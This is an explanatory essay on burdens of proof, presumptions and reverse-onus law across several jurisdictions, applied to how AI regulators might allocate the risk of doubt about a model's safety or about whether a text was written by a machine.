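# The Burden of Proof in AI Regulation: Lessons from Reverse-Onus Law

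## What a burden of proof is and how a presumption moves it

A burden of proof is a legal rule that determines which side in a dispute must prove a fact, and therefore which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle it. Courts normally put the burden on whoever makes the accusation or brings the claim, so a prosecutor must prove guilt and a person who sues must prove the grounds of the suit. Legislatures sometimes reverse this by requiring an accused person or a regulated company to prove something that the state or the claimant would normally have to prove. Lawyers call this a reverse onus ("onus" means burden).

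Regulators of artificial intelligence face the same choice. Tests of whether an AI system is dangerous often leave doubt, as do tests of whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Some legislatures have already chosen. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of computing belongs in its most heavily regulated class. Such rules are easier to judge if we separate who must produce evidence, who loses if doubt remains, and how sure the decision-maker must be. In everyday use, "the burden of proof" covers all three.

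### Who loses when doubt remains

A court must decide whether a disputed fact happened. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann said that "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened" and compared legal fact-finding to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden has failed to prove the fact, so its value is 0 and the court treats it as not having happened. This legal burden, which Americans call the burden of persuasion, is the duty to persuade the decision-maker. It falls on the party who loses if doubt remains at the end.

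The legal burden decided the outcome in the US Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The administrative judge found each side's evidence equally convincing and awarded him the benefits, because the Department of Labor had a "true doubt" rule under which the claimant won a tie. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs formal hearings before federal agencies, puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise, and the Court read "burden of proof" to mean the legal burden. Ondecko was the one asking for an order, so he had to lose a tie. An American AI regulator that wanted companies to lose ties in hearings of this kind would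 therefore be safer getting the reversal written into a statute, since the Court left open whether a clearly worded regulation would be enough.

The evidential burden is lighter. Whoever bears it must produce enough evidence to raise an issue, which the other side must then disprove. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Burden of Proof*, Australia's federal Criminal Code defines it as the burden of pointing to evidence that "suggests a reasonable possibility" that the matter exists. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* gives the standard example of a man on trial for murder who pleads self-defence. He must offer some evidence of it, since the prosecution cannot anticipate every possible excuse. Once he has, the prosecution must prove that he did not act in self-defence. By contrast, in the paper's civil example, a woman who tries to escape a contract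 by saying that she was insane when she accepted it bears both burdens. She must produce evidence of insanity and then persuade the court of it, and if the evidence balances evenly, the contract stands.

Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical" burden, which no law imposes. It is the pressure to answer when the other side's evidence starts to look strong, and it can pass back and forth many times in one case. People who say the burden of proof "shifts" mid-argument usually mean this. A developer facing an alarming test result is under tactical pressure to respond, whatever the statute provides.

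The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. In English criminal trials it is "beyond reasonable doubt", which lawyers unofficially describe as a 99 per cent test, according to ICLR's legal glossary, *Burden and standard of proof*. In civil cases it is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The standard can be in dispute even when the burden is settled, as in the US Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Everyone agreed that an employer who refuses overtime pay must prove that the worker falls within an exemption, but the lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously lowered the standard to more likely than not, which it called the default in American civil litigation. It keeps higher standards for cases where a statute or the Constitution requires one, and for a few unusual cases, such as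 when the government strips a person of citizenship. The workers had argued that the employer controls most of the evidence, as AI developers also do, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to raise the standard.

The burden of proof can decide a wider range of cases when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose a decision-maker puts the probability that a product is dangerous at *p*, and the standard requires a probability above *s*. If the regulator bears the legal burden, it wins only when *p* is above *s*. If the maker bears it, the maker must show safety to the same standard, so it wins only when 1 − *p* is above *s*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *s*. The burden therefore decides the case when *p* is anywhere from 1 − *s* to *s*. That range runs from 5 to 95 per cent when *s* is 0.95, and shrinks to an exact tie when *s* is 0.5. The burden can still matter at the 0.5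 standard in civil and regulatory cases, because a decision-maker with thin evidence about a new technology may be unable to honestly name a probability. Whoever bears the burden then loses. As Prakken and Sartor point out, a fact-finder who is not persuaded that a statement is true need not believe that it is false.

### Presumptions and their triggers

In civil cases, whoever asserts something must normally prove it. A presumption is the usual way to depart from this rule. As Younger explains in *Trial Evidence Series, Part Eleven*, if basic fact A is true, the jury must find fact B unless there is evidence to rebut it. Someone still has to prove fact A, the trigger, but the presumption helps because A is easier to prove than B.

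Ondecko's case involved a presumption as well as the true doubt rule. If a miner with black lung disease had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the disease was presumed to have come from that work. Ten years of employment are much easier to document than the origin of dust in a lung. A more notorious presumption, in Canadian drug law, required anyone caught in possession of a narcotic to prove that they did not mean to sell it. The Supreme Court of Canada struck it down in *Oakes* (1986).

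A full rebuttable presumption moves the legal burden, because the presumed fact stands until the other side disproves it. Some presumptions move only the evidential burden. In American employment-discrimination cases, a worker who makes out a basic case forces the employer to offer a lawful reason for its decision, but the worker must still persuade the court. Small differences in a statute's wording determine which burden moves. The Australian Law Reform Commission explains that under Australia's Criminal Code, a defendant's burden is only evidential by default, but a statute that presumes something "unless the contrary is proved" imposes the legal burden.

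Once a party proves the fact that triggers an irrebuttable presumption, the other side cannot contest what is presumed. Study notes from Oxford University Press class such presumptions as substantive law, using the age of criminal responsibility as their example. This seems right, because an irrebuttable presumption that everyone under ten is incapable of crime has the same effect as a rule that nobody under ten can commit one.

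### One suspect model under four rules

A hypothetical case shows how much these distinctions matter. It involves a developer (a company that builds an AI system) and a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time). A deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses the system on other people, might become involved later. Model testing means giving the model tasks and requests, including attempts to get around its safeguards, and scoring what it does.

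Suppose a regulator suspects that a new frontier model helps people make chemical weapons. The developer gives a planning exercise to forty volunteers without scientific training, half using the model and half using only a search engine. Those with the model do slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. The model refuses most weapons questions, though testers get past the refusals a few times, and experts disagree about whether the answers would be useful. A statute allows a tribunal to block a model that gives material help to weapon-makers, and the standard of proof is "more likely than not". After hearing all the evidence, the tribunal cannot tell which way it points.

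If the regulator bears the legal burden and fails to prove to the tribunal that the model is dangerous, the developer may release it. That decision does not establish that the model is safe, and a better test next year might lead to a different result.

Now suppose the statute presumes that any model trained above a set amount of computing is dangerous, and the developer admits passing that amount. If the presumption imposes only an evidential burden, the developer can meet it by filing its test report, which is enough to make safety a live issue. The regulator must then prove danger and cannot, so the developer wins again. But the developer would have lost at once if it had filed nothing, so the rule lets the regulator see test results that the developer might otherwise have withheld. However, an evidential burden is easy to meet, and a report with little evidence may be enough.

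If the developer bears the legal burden instead, it must persuade the tribunal that the model probably does not give material help. The same evidence from forty volunteers and disagreeing experts is not enough to do that, so the tribunal blocks the release, again without finding that the model is dangerous. The developer can come back with a larger trial or stronger safeguards.

If the presumption is irrebuttable, the tribunal will not consider the test report or even a perfect safety record. The parties can dispute only how much computing went into training. In effect, the legislature has banned models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

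The rules come apart in different places as the evidence changes:

| Rule | Nobody offers evidence on danger | Evidence is inconclusive | Evidence shows the model is safe | Evidence shows the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator bears the legal burden | Released | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Developer bears an evidential burden | Blocked | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Developer bears the legal burden | Blocked | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
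| Irrebuttable presumption of danger | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The first three rules give identical results when the evidence is good. The argument about burdens concerns the first two columns, and it matters for AI to the extent that real models fall in those columns.

### Strict liability, disclosure duties and licences

Several other legal tools also make things harder for a developer. Most of them don't shift the burden of proof, although people often say they do.

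Strict liability means a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took every care. It makes no assumption about whether the company was careless, because carelessness does not matter. The victim usually still has to prove the harm and its cause. A duty of care requires a company to behave as a reasonable company would, and the person who sues for a breach normally has to prove it. A disclosure duty requires a company to hand over documents or test results. It changes who has the evidence but not who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

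The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew, combined several of these. Fernandez (2023) analysed the proposal in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. The proposal would have required companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. If a company had breached a duty of care, the court would in certain circumstances presume that the breach led to the AI output that caused the damage. Fernandez distinguished this from a full reversal, in which the victim bears no burden and the company must prove that the conditions of liability are absent.

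She thought the proposal too weak and wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems, with a reversed burden of proof on fault for other high-risk ones. Her main reason was that developers know far more than victims about how a system was built and tested. She also doubted that judges could work out how much care was enough for a technology that its own engineers struggle to explain. Strict liability avoids that second problem, but it could keep the hypothetical weapons model off the market only by deterring the developer. Victims of an attack would also still have to trace the weapon back to the model.

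A licence requirement, by contrast, does place a burden on the applicant. American drug law is the clearest case. Under the US Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market without an approval in effect, and the court in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* stated that the sponsor bears the burden of showing that the drug is safe and effective. Doubt about safety is enough for refusal. The statutory text quoted in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* requires the agency to refuse approval if tests show that a drug is unsafe or if they "do not show that such drug is safe". Having too little information to decide is a further ground. Nuclear licensing has worked the same way. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof* rule, as posted in 2018, the applicant has the burden unless the presiding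 officer orders otherwise.

In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission wrote that countries that require approval before sale "reverse the burden of proving injury" by treating products as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. It gave drugs, pesticides and food additives as examples. Where no approval system exists, the Commission thought a regulator might place the burden on a producer or importer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

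For the invented model, then, a licensing requirement leads to the same results as a presumption that puts the legal burden on the developer, but the two differ in when the developer can sell. If a regulator has to bring a case to invoke the presumption, the developer can usually keep selling until it loses. Under a licensing requirement, the developer has to obtain the licence before selling and bears the expense of any delay.

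### Presuming danger and presuming a machine

Two presumptions are at issue in AI regulation. One is that a system is unsafe, and the other is that an output, such as an essay, a photograph or a social media account, does not come from a human.

Lord Hoffmann's binary, in which a fact either happened or did not, suits questions of authorship fairly well. A person either typed a given sentence or did not, and the difficulty is finding out which, although the binary fits less well when someone edits a machine's draft. Safety is harder to treat this way because it is a forecast about what many users will do with a system, and it comes in degrees. A legislature that presumes a model unsafe must therefore also decide how much risk counts as unsafe before anyone can rebut the presumption.

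Different presumptions may also require different people to rebut them. A presumption of danger falls most naturally on the developer, who has the model, the training records and the test results. A carelessly drafted law could instead put the burden on a deployer that bought access to the system and may have none of these. A presumption of machine origin can fall on someone who has never used AI, such as a student whose essay a detection program has flagged or the owner of an account that a platform suspects of being automated. The student might have early drafts to show, or might have written the essay in one sitting and kept nothing.

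## When criminal courts allow the accused to bear the burden

Reversing the burden of proof is hardest to justify in a criminal trial, because an accused person who fails to prove something may go to prison. Legislatures still do it in laws on drugs, drink-driving, counterfeiting and terrorism, among others. Courts have upheld some of these reversals and rejected others, repeatedly citing the same few considerations.

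The presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Its best-known English statement comes from the House of Lords in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935). Reginald Woolmington shot his wife after she left him. He said the gun went off by accident while he was threatening to kill himself. The trial judge told the jury to treat the killing as murder unless Woolmington satisfied them that it was something less, and the jury convicted him. The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Viscount Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" of English criminal law. The only exceptions he allowed were insanity and any that Parliament enacted. Gray, in *Presumption of innocence in Australia*, lists the usual reasons for the rule, including that a mistaken conviction is the worst error a criminal court can make and that the state has far greater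 resources than the accused.

### Conviction despite a reasonable doubt

An accused person who bears a legal burden usually has to meet it only on the balance of probabilities, but even this lowers the certainty needed to convict. Suppose a man carrying a bag of cocaine says he did not know what was in it, and the jury thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he is telling the truth. If the prosecution must prove that he knew, the jury has to acquit because it is only 60 per cent sure, but it has to convict if he must prove that he did not know.

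The Supreme Court of Canada has built its case law around this effect. In *R. v. Whyte* (1988), police found a drunk man slumped over the wheel of a parked car. Having "care or control" of a car while impaired was a crime, and the statute deemed anyone in the driver's seat to have it unless he proved that he had not got in to set the car in motion. The Court thought it made no difference whether this was called an excuse or part of the offence. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 11(d)*, a legal burden on "any factor affecting verdict" limits the presumption of innocence guaranteed by section 11(d) of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The government can then try to justify the limit as reasonable and proportionate under section 1, and in *Whyte* it succeeded. According to a later judgment quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the statutory presumption survived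 because an accused could rebut it by showing some other purpose for sitting there.

Evidential burdens raise fewer concerns. Canadian courts see no breach in requiring someone who pleads a defence to point to some evidence for it, since the prosecution must still prove every element of the offence. But a statute can also let the prosecution prove one fact and have an element of the offence presumed from it, unless the accused offers evidence against that element. An accused who offers none may then go to prison even though the proven fact leaves room for doubt about the presumed one, so much depends on how reliably the first indicates the second.

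### How well the trigger predicts the presumed fact

Police searched David Oakes and found eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and $619.45 in cash, according to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow. Canadian law presumed that anyone possessing a narcotic meant to sell it, so he faced up to life imprisonment unless he could prove otherwise. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that fighting drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right. But it struck down the presumption because it thought it irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner planned to sell it.

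A minimum quantity would have made the inference stronger. Gray describes several Australian statutes under which an intention to sell is presumed only above a set amount. The reliability of such a presumption depends on the amount the legislature chooses, and the same problem arises when a rule is triggered by an amount of computing.

The US Supreme Court had been examining for decades whether the fact proved in such cases was rationally connected to the fact presumed. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), a federal statute made it a crime for someone with a conviction for violence to receive a gun that had crossed state lines, and presumed from possession alone that the gun had crossed them. The Court found no rational connection between the two, since the owner might have bought the gun in his own state or before the statute existed.

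*Leary v. United States* (1969) set a minimum strength for the link. Customs officers had found marijuana on Timothy Leary and his daughter at the Mexican border, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported. The Court required "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact was more likely than not to follow from the proved one. After reviewing evidence on the marijuana trade, it accepted that most of the drug came from abroad but could not conclude that most people who possessed it knew this.

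In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police stopped a car carrying three men and a teenage girl and saw two handguns in the girl's open handbag. New York law let jurors infer that everyone in a car possesses any gun found in it. The Court upheld the men's convictions by five votes to four because the judge had told jurors they could reject the inference, and because the inference was reasonable on the facts. The test is stricter when jurors must apply a presumption, as the prosecution cannot then rest its whole case on it unless the proven fact is enough to establish the presumed fact beyond reasonable doubt.

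The gap between the two American standards is large. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who trigger a presumption are guilty. The presumption easily satisfies a "more likely than not" test, but the ten innocent people must rebut it to avoid conviction. If they bear the legal burden and only four can prove their innocence, the courts will convict the other six.

Canadian judges discussed all three American cases in *Oakes* and chose a stricter rule. Under that rule, a presumption can breach the presumption of innocence even if it has a rational link, though the link helps the government to justify the breach. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Downey and Reynolds* (1992), the majority wrote that a presumption avoids a breach only if proof of the trigger "leads inexorably" to the presumed fact. The statute presumed that anyone who lived with a prostitute, or was habitually in the company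 of prostitutes, was living on the earnings of prostitution. That does not follow inexorably, since a prostitute may have a flatmate who pays half the rent. But the presumption applied only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", so the accused bore only an evidential burden. Prosecutors also had trouble finding witnesses, because many prostitutes were too frightened to testify against their pimps. Four judges upheld the presumption as a justified limit and three dissented.

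In *R. v. Morrison* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a presumption even though it placed only an evidential burden on the accused. The statute presumed, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that a person who is told an age believes it. Morrison had posted an online advertisement titled, in part, "Daddy looking for his little girl". A police officer replied as "Mia", aged 14, and over two months Morrison proposed sexual activity to her, according to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2019). To be guilty of child luring, he had to believe that she was under 16. He said he thought she was an adult playing a role and determined to stay in character, according to the Canadian technology-law association CAN-TECH Law.

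The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously struck this presumption down because people can be told an age online without believing it. It also held that convenience for the prosecutor could not justify the risk of convicting an innocent person. According to the Department of Justice's summary, a government defending such a presumption must show that the offence cannot operate effectively without it. Prosecutors in a police sting have a record of every message and can ask the jury to infer from the whole conversation what the accused believed. In *Downey*, by contrast, the best witnesses were often unwilling to speak. This difference in the available evidence may explain the different results, although the newer test is so demanding that the government might find *Downey* harder to win today.

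### "Reasonable limits" in Strasbourg and London

The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive. In 1979, Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel from Zaire and left with a trunk. According to the judgment published by the legal database BAILII, customs officers forced the lock and found 10 kg of cannabis under a welded false bottom. Salabiaku said he had mistaken the trunk for his parcel. A French appeal court set aside his conviction for the crime of importing narcotics but upheld his conviction for the customs offence of smuggling. The outcomes differed because customs law presumed that anyone in possession of contraband was liable.

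In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the Strasbourg court found no violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, but it required states to keep presumptions "within reasonable limits" that take into account what is at stake for the accused and preserve the rights of the defence. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission (2016), the French rule stayed within those limits because Salabiaku could have avoided liability by proving *force majeure*, an event beyond his control. That defence was narrow for someone who claimed to have made an honest mistake.

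British courts apply the same Convention under the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires them to interpret statutes compatibly with it where they can. This allows them to reduce a reversed burden from legal to evidential, as the House of Lords did in *R v Lambert* (2001). Lambert possessed a package of drugs, and the statute gave him a defence if he could "prove" that he did not know what it contained. Lord Steyn pointed out that, under a legal burden, a jury would have to convict him even if his story was as likely to be true as not. Knowledge bore directly on whether he deserved blame, so most of the judges read "prove" as requiring only some evidence. Glover (2006) explains in *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* that this reading was not strictly binding, because the appeal depended on whether the 1998 Act applied to earlier trials. Later courts still followed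 it.

Two years later, in *R v Johnstone* (2003), the House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion. Robert Johnstone had posted compact discs, most of them bootleg concert recordings labelled with the performers' names, which leading performers register as trade marks. A trader has a defence if he reasonably believed that he was not infringing a trade mark, and the court placed the legal burden of proving this on him. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, quotes Lord Nicholls on the difficulty of combating counterfeiting and the "comparative ease" with which an accused trader can respond. Johnstone's conviction still did not stand, because a performer's name on a disc may simply describe its contents.

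The House of Lords reached both results on one day in October 2004, when it decided two appeals together as *Sheldrake v DPP*. Sheldrake had been over the alcohol limit while in charge of a car. He had a defence if he proved there was no likelihood of his driving while still over the limit. A lower court had reduced his burden to an evidential one because it thought the offence was aimed only at the danger of driving. The House of Lords unanimously restored the legal burden. Lord Carswell thought that being drunk in charge of a car was antisocial in itself, and that the driver was "the person best placed to know" whether he was likely to drive.

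The other appeal concerned membership of a banned organisation. According to the LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.4 of 2002) sub nom R v A* (2003), a case summary for London criminal solicitors, a man known as A arrived in Britain in April 2001 and told people at his hostel that he belonged to Hamas. The statute gave him a defence if he proved that the group was not banned when he joined or began to profess membership, and that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned. A majority of the House of Lords reduced this to an evidential burden. Someone could join a lawful group, do nothing after the government banned it, and still face up to ten years in prison. Proving inactivity would be nearly impossible, because terrorist groups do not keep minutes and other members would be unlikely to testify.

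### The considerations that recur

In *S v Manamela* (2000), South Africa's Constitutional Court replaced a legal burden on the accused with an evidential one. The statute required anyone who had acquired stolen goods to prove that they had reasonable cause to believe the seller was entitled to sell them. The majority required the accused only to produce some evidence of reasonable cause, while two judges would have kept the legal burden. An ordinary buyer of a second-hand radio seldom keeps proof of why the seller seemed honest, but can usually say where and from whom the radio came, which gives the police something to check.

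Taken together, the cases suggest five considerations:

| Consideration | Makes a reversal easier to justify | Makes it harder to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Link between trigger and presumed fact | The presumed fact nearly always follows | It often does not, as with a small amount of a drug (*Oakes*) or a stated age online (*Morrison*) |
| Place of the fact in the offence | It excuses conduct that is already blameworthy, such as being drunk in charge of a car (*Sheldrake*) | It is what makes the conduct blameworthy, such as knowing that a package contains drugs (*Lambert*) |
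| Ease of proof | An innocent person can readily show it, for example by producing a licence | An innocent person may have only their word, or must prove inactivity (the terrorism appeal) |
| Penalty | A fine or short sentence | A long prison term |
| Whether an evidential burden would do | The prosecution could not answer false defences even after hearing them | The accused's account gives the prosecution enough to investigate (*Manamela*) |

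Judges disagree about how to apply some of these, especially whether a fact belongs to the offence or to a defence. Lord Steyn warned in *Lambert* that a drafter can move almost anything from the definition of a crime into a defence. Glover recounts the legal scholar Glanville Williams's example that "all animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs". Campbell replied that an offence describes conduct the law has a reason to oppose, while a defence describes what excuses it. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong but excusable on medical grounds disagrees with someone who sees nothing wrong in a medical abortion, even if both would permit the same operations. In *Sheldrake*, the House of Lords relied partly on history to decide the question. Being drunk in charge of a carriage had been an offence since 1872, and Parliament added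 the defence about the likelihood of driving only in 1956.

The penalty raises a different difficulty, because dangerous crimes carry heavy sentences. A wrongful conviction therefore does most damage to the accused in the cases where the public most needs protection. Justice Sachs of South Africa's Constitutional Court argued in *State v Coetzee* (1997) that the seriousness of a crime should not count at all in favour of reversing the burden. If it did, he wrote, it would count for murder, rape and robbery too, and "nothing would be left of the presumption of innocence" except in trivial cases. British judges do take seriousness into account. The Australian Law Reform Commission notes that it helped to justify a legal burden in *R v Williams (Orette)*, about an imitation firearm that could be converted into a real one, but not in *Lambert*, even though the judges regarded drug trafficking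 as a notorious evil.

### Where courts disagree

Canadian courts treat a legal burden on the accused to prove anything that affects the verdict as a breach of the presumption of innocence, which the state must justify. The US Supreme Court gives legislatures more freedom to place the burden on the accused when they define the issue as a defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), it let New York require a man accused of murder to prove the extreme emotional disturbance that would reduce his crime to manslaughter, because the prosecution still had to prove every element of murder.

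Australia has no national bill of rights, and Gray finds that its High Court has generally upheld reversed burdens. Under the federal Criminal Code, someone caught with more than a set quantity of a drug bears the legal burden of proving that they did not intend to traffic in it, and faces up to 25 years in prison if the quantity is large enough. Gray argues that more recent High Court decisions, which treat an accusatorial trial as essential to a court's constitutional role, may open such provisions to challenge.

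British judges have also disagreed about how far to trust Parliament. In April 2004, the Court of Appeal issued guidance, reported in the Law Gazette, that told judges to assume Parliament would not have created a legal burden without good reason. Six months later, in *Sheldrake*, Lord Bingham doubted that approach, because it could give too much weight to the statute under review and too little to the presumption of innocence.

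In *John Howard Society of Saskatchewan v Saskatchewan* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada extended the presumption of innocence to prison disciplinary proceedings in which an inmate could be punished with segregation or lose time earned towards early release. It held that prisons must prove these charges beyond reasonable doubt. The case concerned the standard of proof rather than a reversed burden, but the objection was the same as in *Whyte*, that someone could suffer serious punishment despite a reasonable doubt. The ruling also suggests that a legislature cannot avoid the presumption of innocence just by calling a proceeding disciplinary.

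### Does knowing more make it fair to bear the burden?

Lord Carswell's remark about the driver is a version of an old argument that the accused should prove the truth because the accused knows it. In *R v Turner* (1816), an English court made a man accused of illegally killing game prove that he was qualified to hunt, since that was "peculiarly within" his knowledge. Justice Isaacs of Australia's High Court used the same reasoning in a 1922 customs case. The argument assumes that the accused knows the fact better than the prosecution does, that someone who knows a fact better can prove it more easily, and that whoever can prove it more easily should bear the legal burden.

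If defendants had to prove whatever they know better than the prosecutor, they would have to prove their state of mind in almost every serious crime. Woolmington, for example, would have had to prove that he shot his wife by accident. In *Tot*, the US Supreme Court objected that defendants nearly always know at least as much about the facts as the prosecution, so this reasoning would justify a burden on all of them. An innocent person may also know less than a guilty one. For example, a smuggler knows who packed the bag and who is waiting for it, but may have tricked a courier who knows neither into carrying it.

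An accused person may know all the relevant facts and still be unable to prove them. Morrison knew whether he believed that Mia was 14, but he could offer little beyond his own word, and a guilty man would have given the same account. Let *a* be the chance that an innocent person can produce convincing evidence of innocence, and *b* the chance that a guilty person can produce something equally convincing. A reversed legal burden then convicts a share 1 − *a* of the innocent people who come to trial and acquits a share *b* of the guilty. The rule works well when *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, which the accused's greater knowledge does not by itself guarantee. If *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the verdict depends mostly on how good a witness the accused is.

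According to Canada's Department of Justice, the Supreme Court of Canada sees no breach of the presumption of innocence in requiring someone to produce a firearm registration certificate, because anyone who has the certificate can show it and its absence proves the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The same reasoning does not apply to facts without documents. The Australian Law Reform Commission quotes a warning from the Australian government's drafting guide that if a fact is hard for the prosecution to prove, it may also be hard for the defendant to prove.

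Even if the accused could prove the fact more easily, an evidential burden would already make them come forward with what they know, and the prosecution could then investigate it. A legal burden adds protection only against false defences that the prosecution could not disprove even after hearing them. Claims about private beliefs are the obvious example, but innocent people also struggle most to prove such claims, so the argument from special knowledge is weakest in the cases where prosecutors most need it.

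The case for placing the burden on the accused is stronger when other people can check what the accused knows. The Consumer Action Law Centre, an Australian advocacy group, told the Law Reform Commission that evidence of corporate misconduct "invariably exists within the corporate entity", so it wanted companies to bear the burden. An AI developer can likewise let outsiders repeat its tests, although the results might still leave the model's safety in doubt. By contrast, a student who wrote an essay without AI but kept no drafts is in much the same position as Morrison.

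## How the rules change for companies and regulated trades

Most AI laws bind companies, which cannot go to prison, and rely on fines and on orders that keep a product off the market. Much of the reasoning in the criminal cases concerned what a wrongful conviction does to a person, so it may be a poor guide when a developer stands to lose money or a launch date. Over decades of cases about pollution, workplace accidents, advertising and railroads, courts have let legislatures reverse the burden more readily.

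### Proven pollution, presumed carelessness

In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a contractor to dispose of its rubbish. The contractor covered several freshwater springs with fill, piled garbage on top to within twenty feet of a creek, and polluted the water. Ontario prosecuted the city as well as the contractor. The statute banned discharging harmful material into water, or causing or permitting its discharge, but did not mention fault. The lower courts disagreed about whether the prosecution had to prove fault.

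Judges had usually read statutes creating public welfare offences in one of two ways. One reading required the prosecution to prove that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, which is very hard against a large organisation. Under the other, known as absolute liability, the defendant was guilty even if it was not at fault. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Dickson added a middle category. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did the prohibited act. The defendant can then avoid conviction through the due diligence defence, by proving on the balance of probabilities that it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call this category strict liability, although strict liability in civil law does not allow this defence.

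Dickson reasoned that normally only the defendant knows what it did to prevent the breach, particularly if it is "a large and complex corporation". He also thought the burden fair because the alternative was absolute liability, which allows no defence. That second reason is weaker. Libman, in *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, cites the legal scholar Don Stuart's objection that the Court could instead have made the prosecution prove carelessness.

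A company proves due diligence by showing that it had a proper system for preventing the offence and took reasonable steps to make it work. This is much easier to prove than a private belief like Morrison's, because a working system leaves inspection logs, training records and repair bills. The Court also considered who had control. A city can supervise the contractors it hires, so it cannot escape responsibility by contracting the work out. A homeowner who pays someone to collect rubbish is probably not responsible if the collector dumps it in a river.

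### Five votes to four

The due diligence defence predated Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, so the Supreme Court later had to decide whether it satisfied the test from *Oakes*. It did so in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991). The company had advertised holidays at "wholesale prices" while allegedly charging customers more than it had paid for them. Misleading advertising carried up to five years in prison, and the statute required the defendant to prove due diligence. Seven of the nine judges found that this breached the presumption of innocence, because a court could convict a defendant who had quite possibly been careful. Three of those seven thought the breach was justified and joined the two judges who saw no breach, so the court upheld the burden by five votes to four.

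The judges disagreed mainly about whether an evidential burden would have been enough. Justice Iacobucci thought it would not, because prosecutors would then have to prove facts that mostly only the company knew. Chief Justice Lamer replied that Parliament could presume carelessness from a false advertisement and let the defendant rebut it with less evidence. He thought jailing innocent people could not be justified, and added that Parliament could keep the full legal burden if it removed the prison term, which would intrude far less on constitutional rights.

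The Court also struck out two further conditions that would have denied the defence to a company that had taken every care over an advertisement but failed to warn customers promptly about the error. The company had no liberty to lose, but the Court let it rely on the rights of human defendants because the same provisions applied to both. Companies might not be able to make that argument against a statute that applied only to them.

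Libman, an Ontario judge, argues that the ruling has become more vulnerable for offences that carry prison. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed investigators to obtain search warrants for evidence of due diligence, so prosecutors depend less on the defendant than Dickson assumed. Parliament has since replaced the misleading-advertising offence with a civil procedure and a crime that requires proof of a guilty state of mind, which suggests that the reversed burden was not essential. The penalties for other regulatory offences have grown. A misleading statement under Ontario's Securities Act can bring a fine of C$5 million and almost five years in prison. Libman would require prosecutors who want a prison sentence to say so before the trial and then prove a guilty state of mind. The reversed burden would remain if they wanted only a fine.

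The reversed burden also had defenders. In 1990 Ontario's Court of Appeal had reduced it to an evidential one in a prosecution of the builder Ellis Don, after a worker stepped onto a poorly supported wooden structure in a lift shaft and fell thirteen floors to his death. Kehoe (1991), in *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offences*, accused the judges of applying criminal-law principles mechanically to safety rules, and warned that firms might become less vigilant under the lighter burden. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the legal burden in 1992. Neither side had much evidence. Kehoe was making a prediction, and a critic quoted by Libman complained that nobody had shown the lighter burden made convictions hard to win.

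### A reversing digger and a scalding bath

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer accused of failing to do so must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Mr Davies, who ran a plant-hire firm, was prosecuted after a reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. In *R v Davies (David Janway)* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the legal burden on him, quoting Justice Cory's judgment in the Canadian case *Wholesale Travel*. The judges admitted that a jury might convict Davies without being sure that he could have done more.

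The judges thought this fair partly because the prosecution first had to prove that Davies owed a duty to the dead man and had exposed him to risk. They wrote in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) that proving this is "not a formality", because the cause of an accident may be unknown or debatable. Davies would also know what precautions he had taken. If he only had to raise the defence rather than prove it, the trial would focus on what the inspectors thought he should have done, and they might lack the expertise to judge that in complicated cases. The judges also took into account that he did not face prison.

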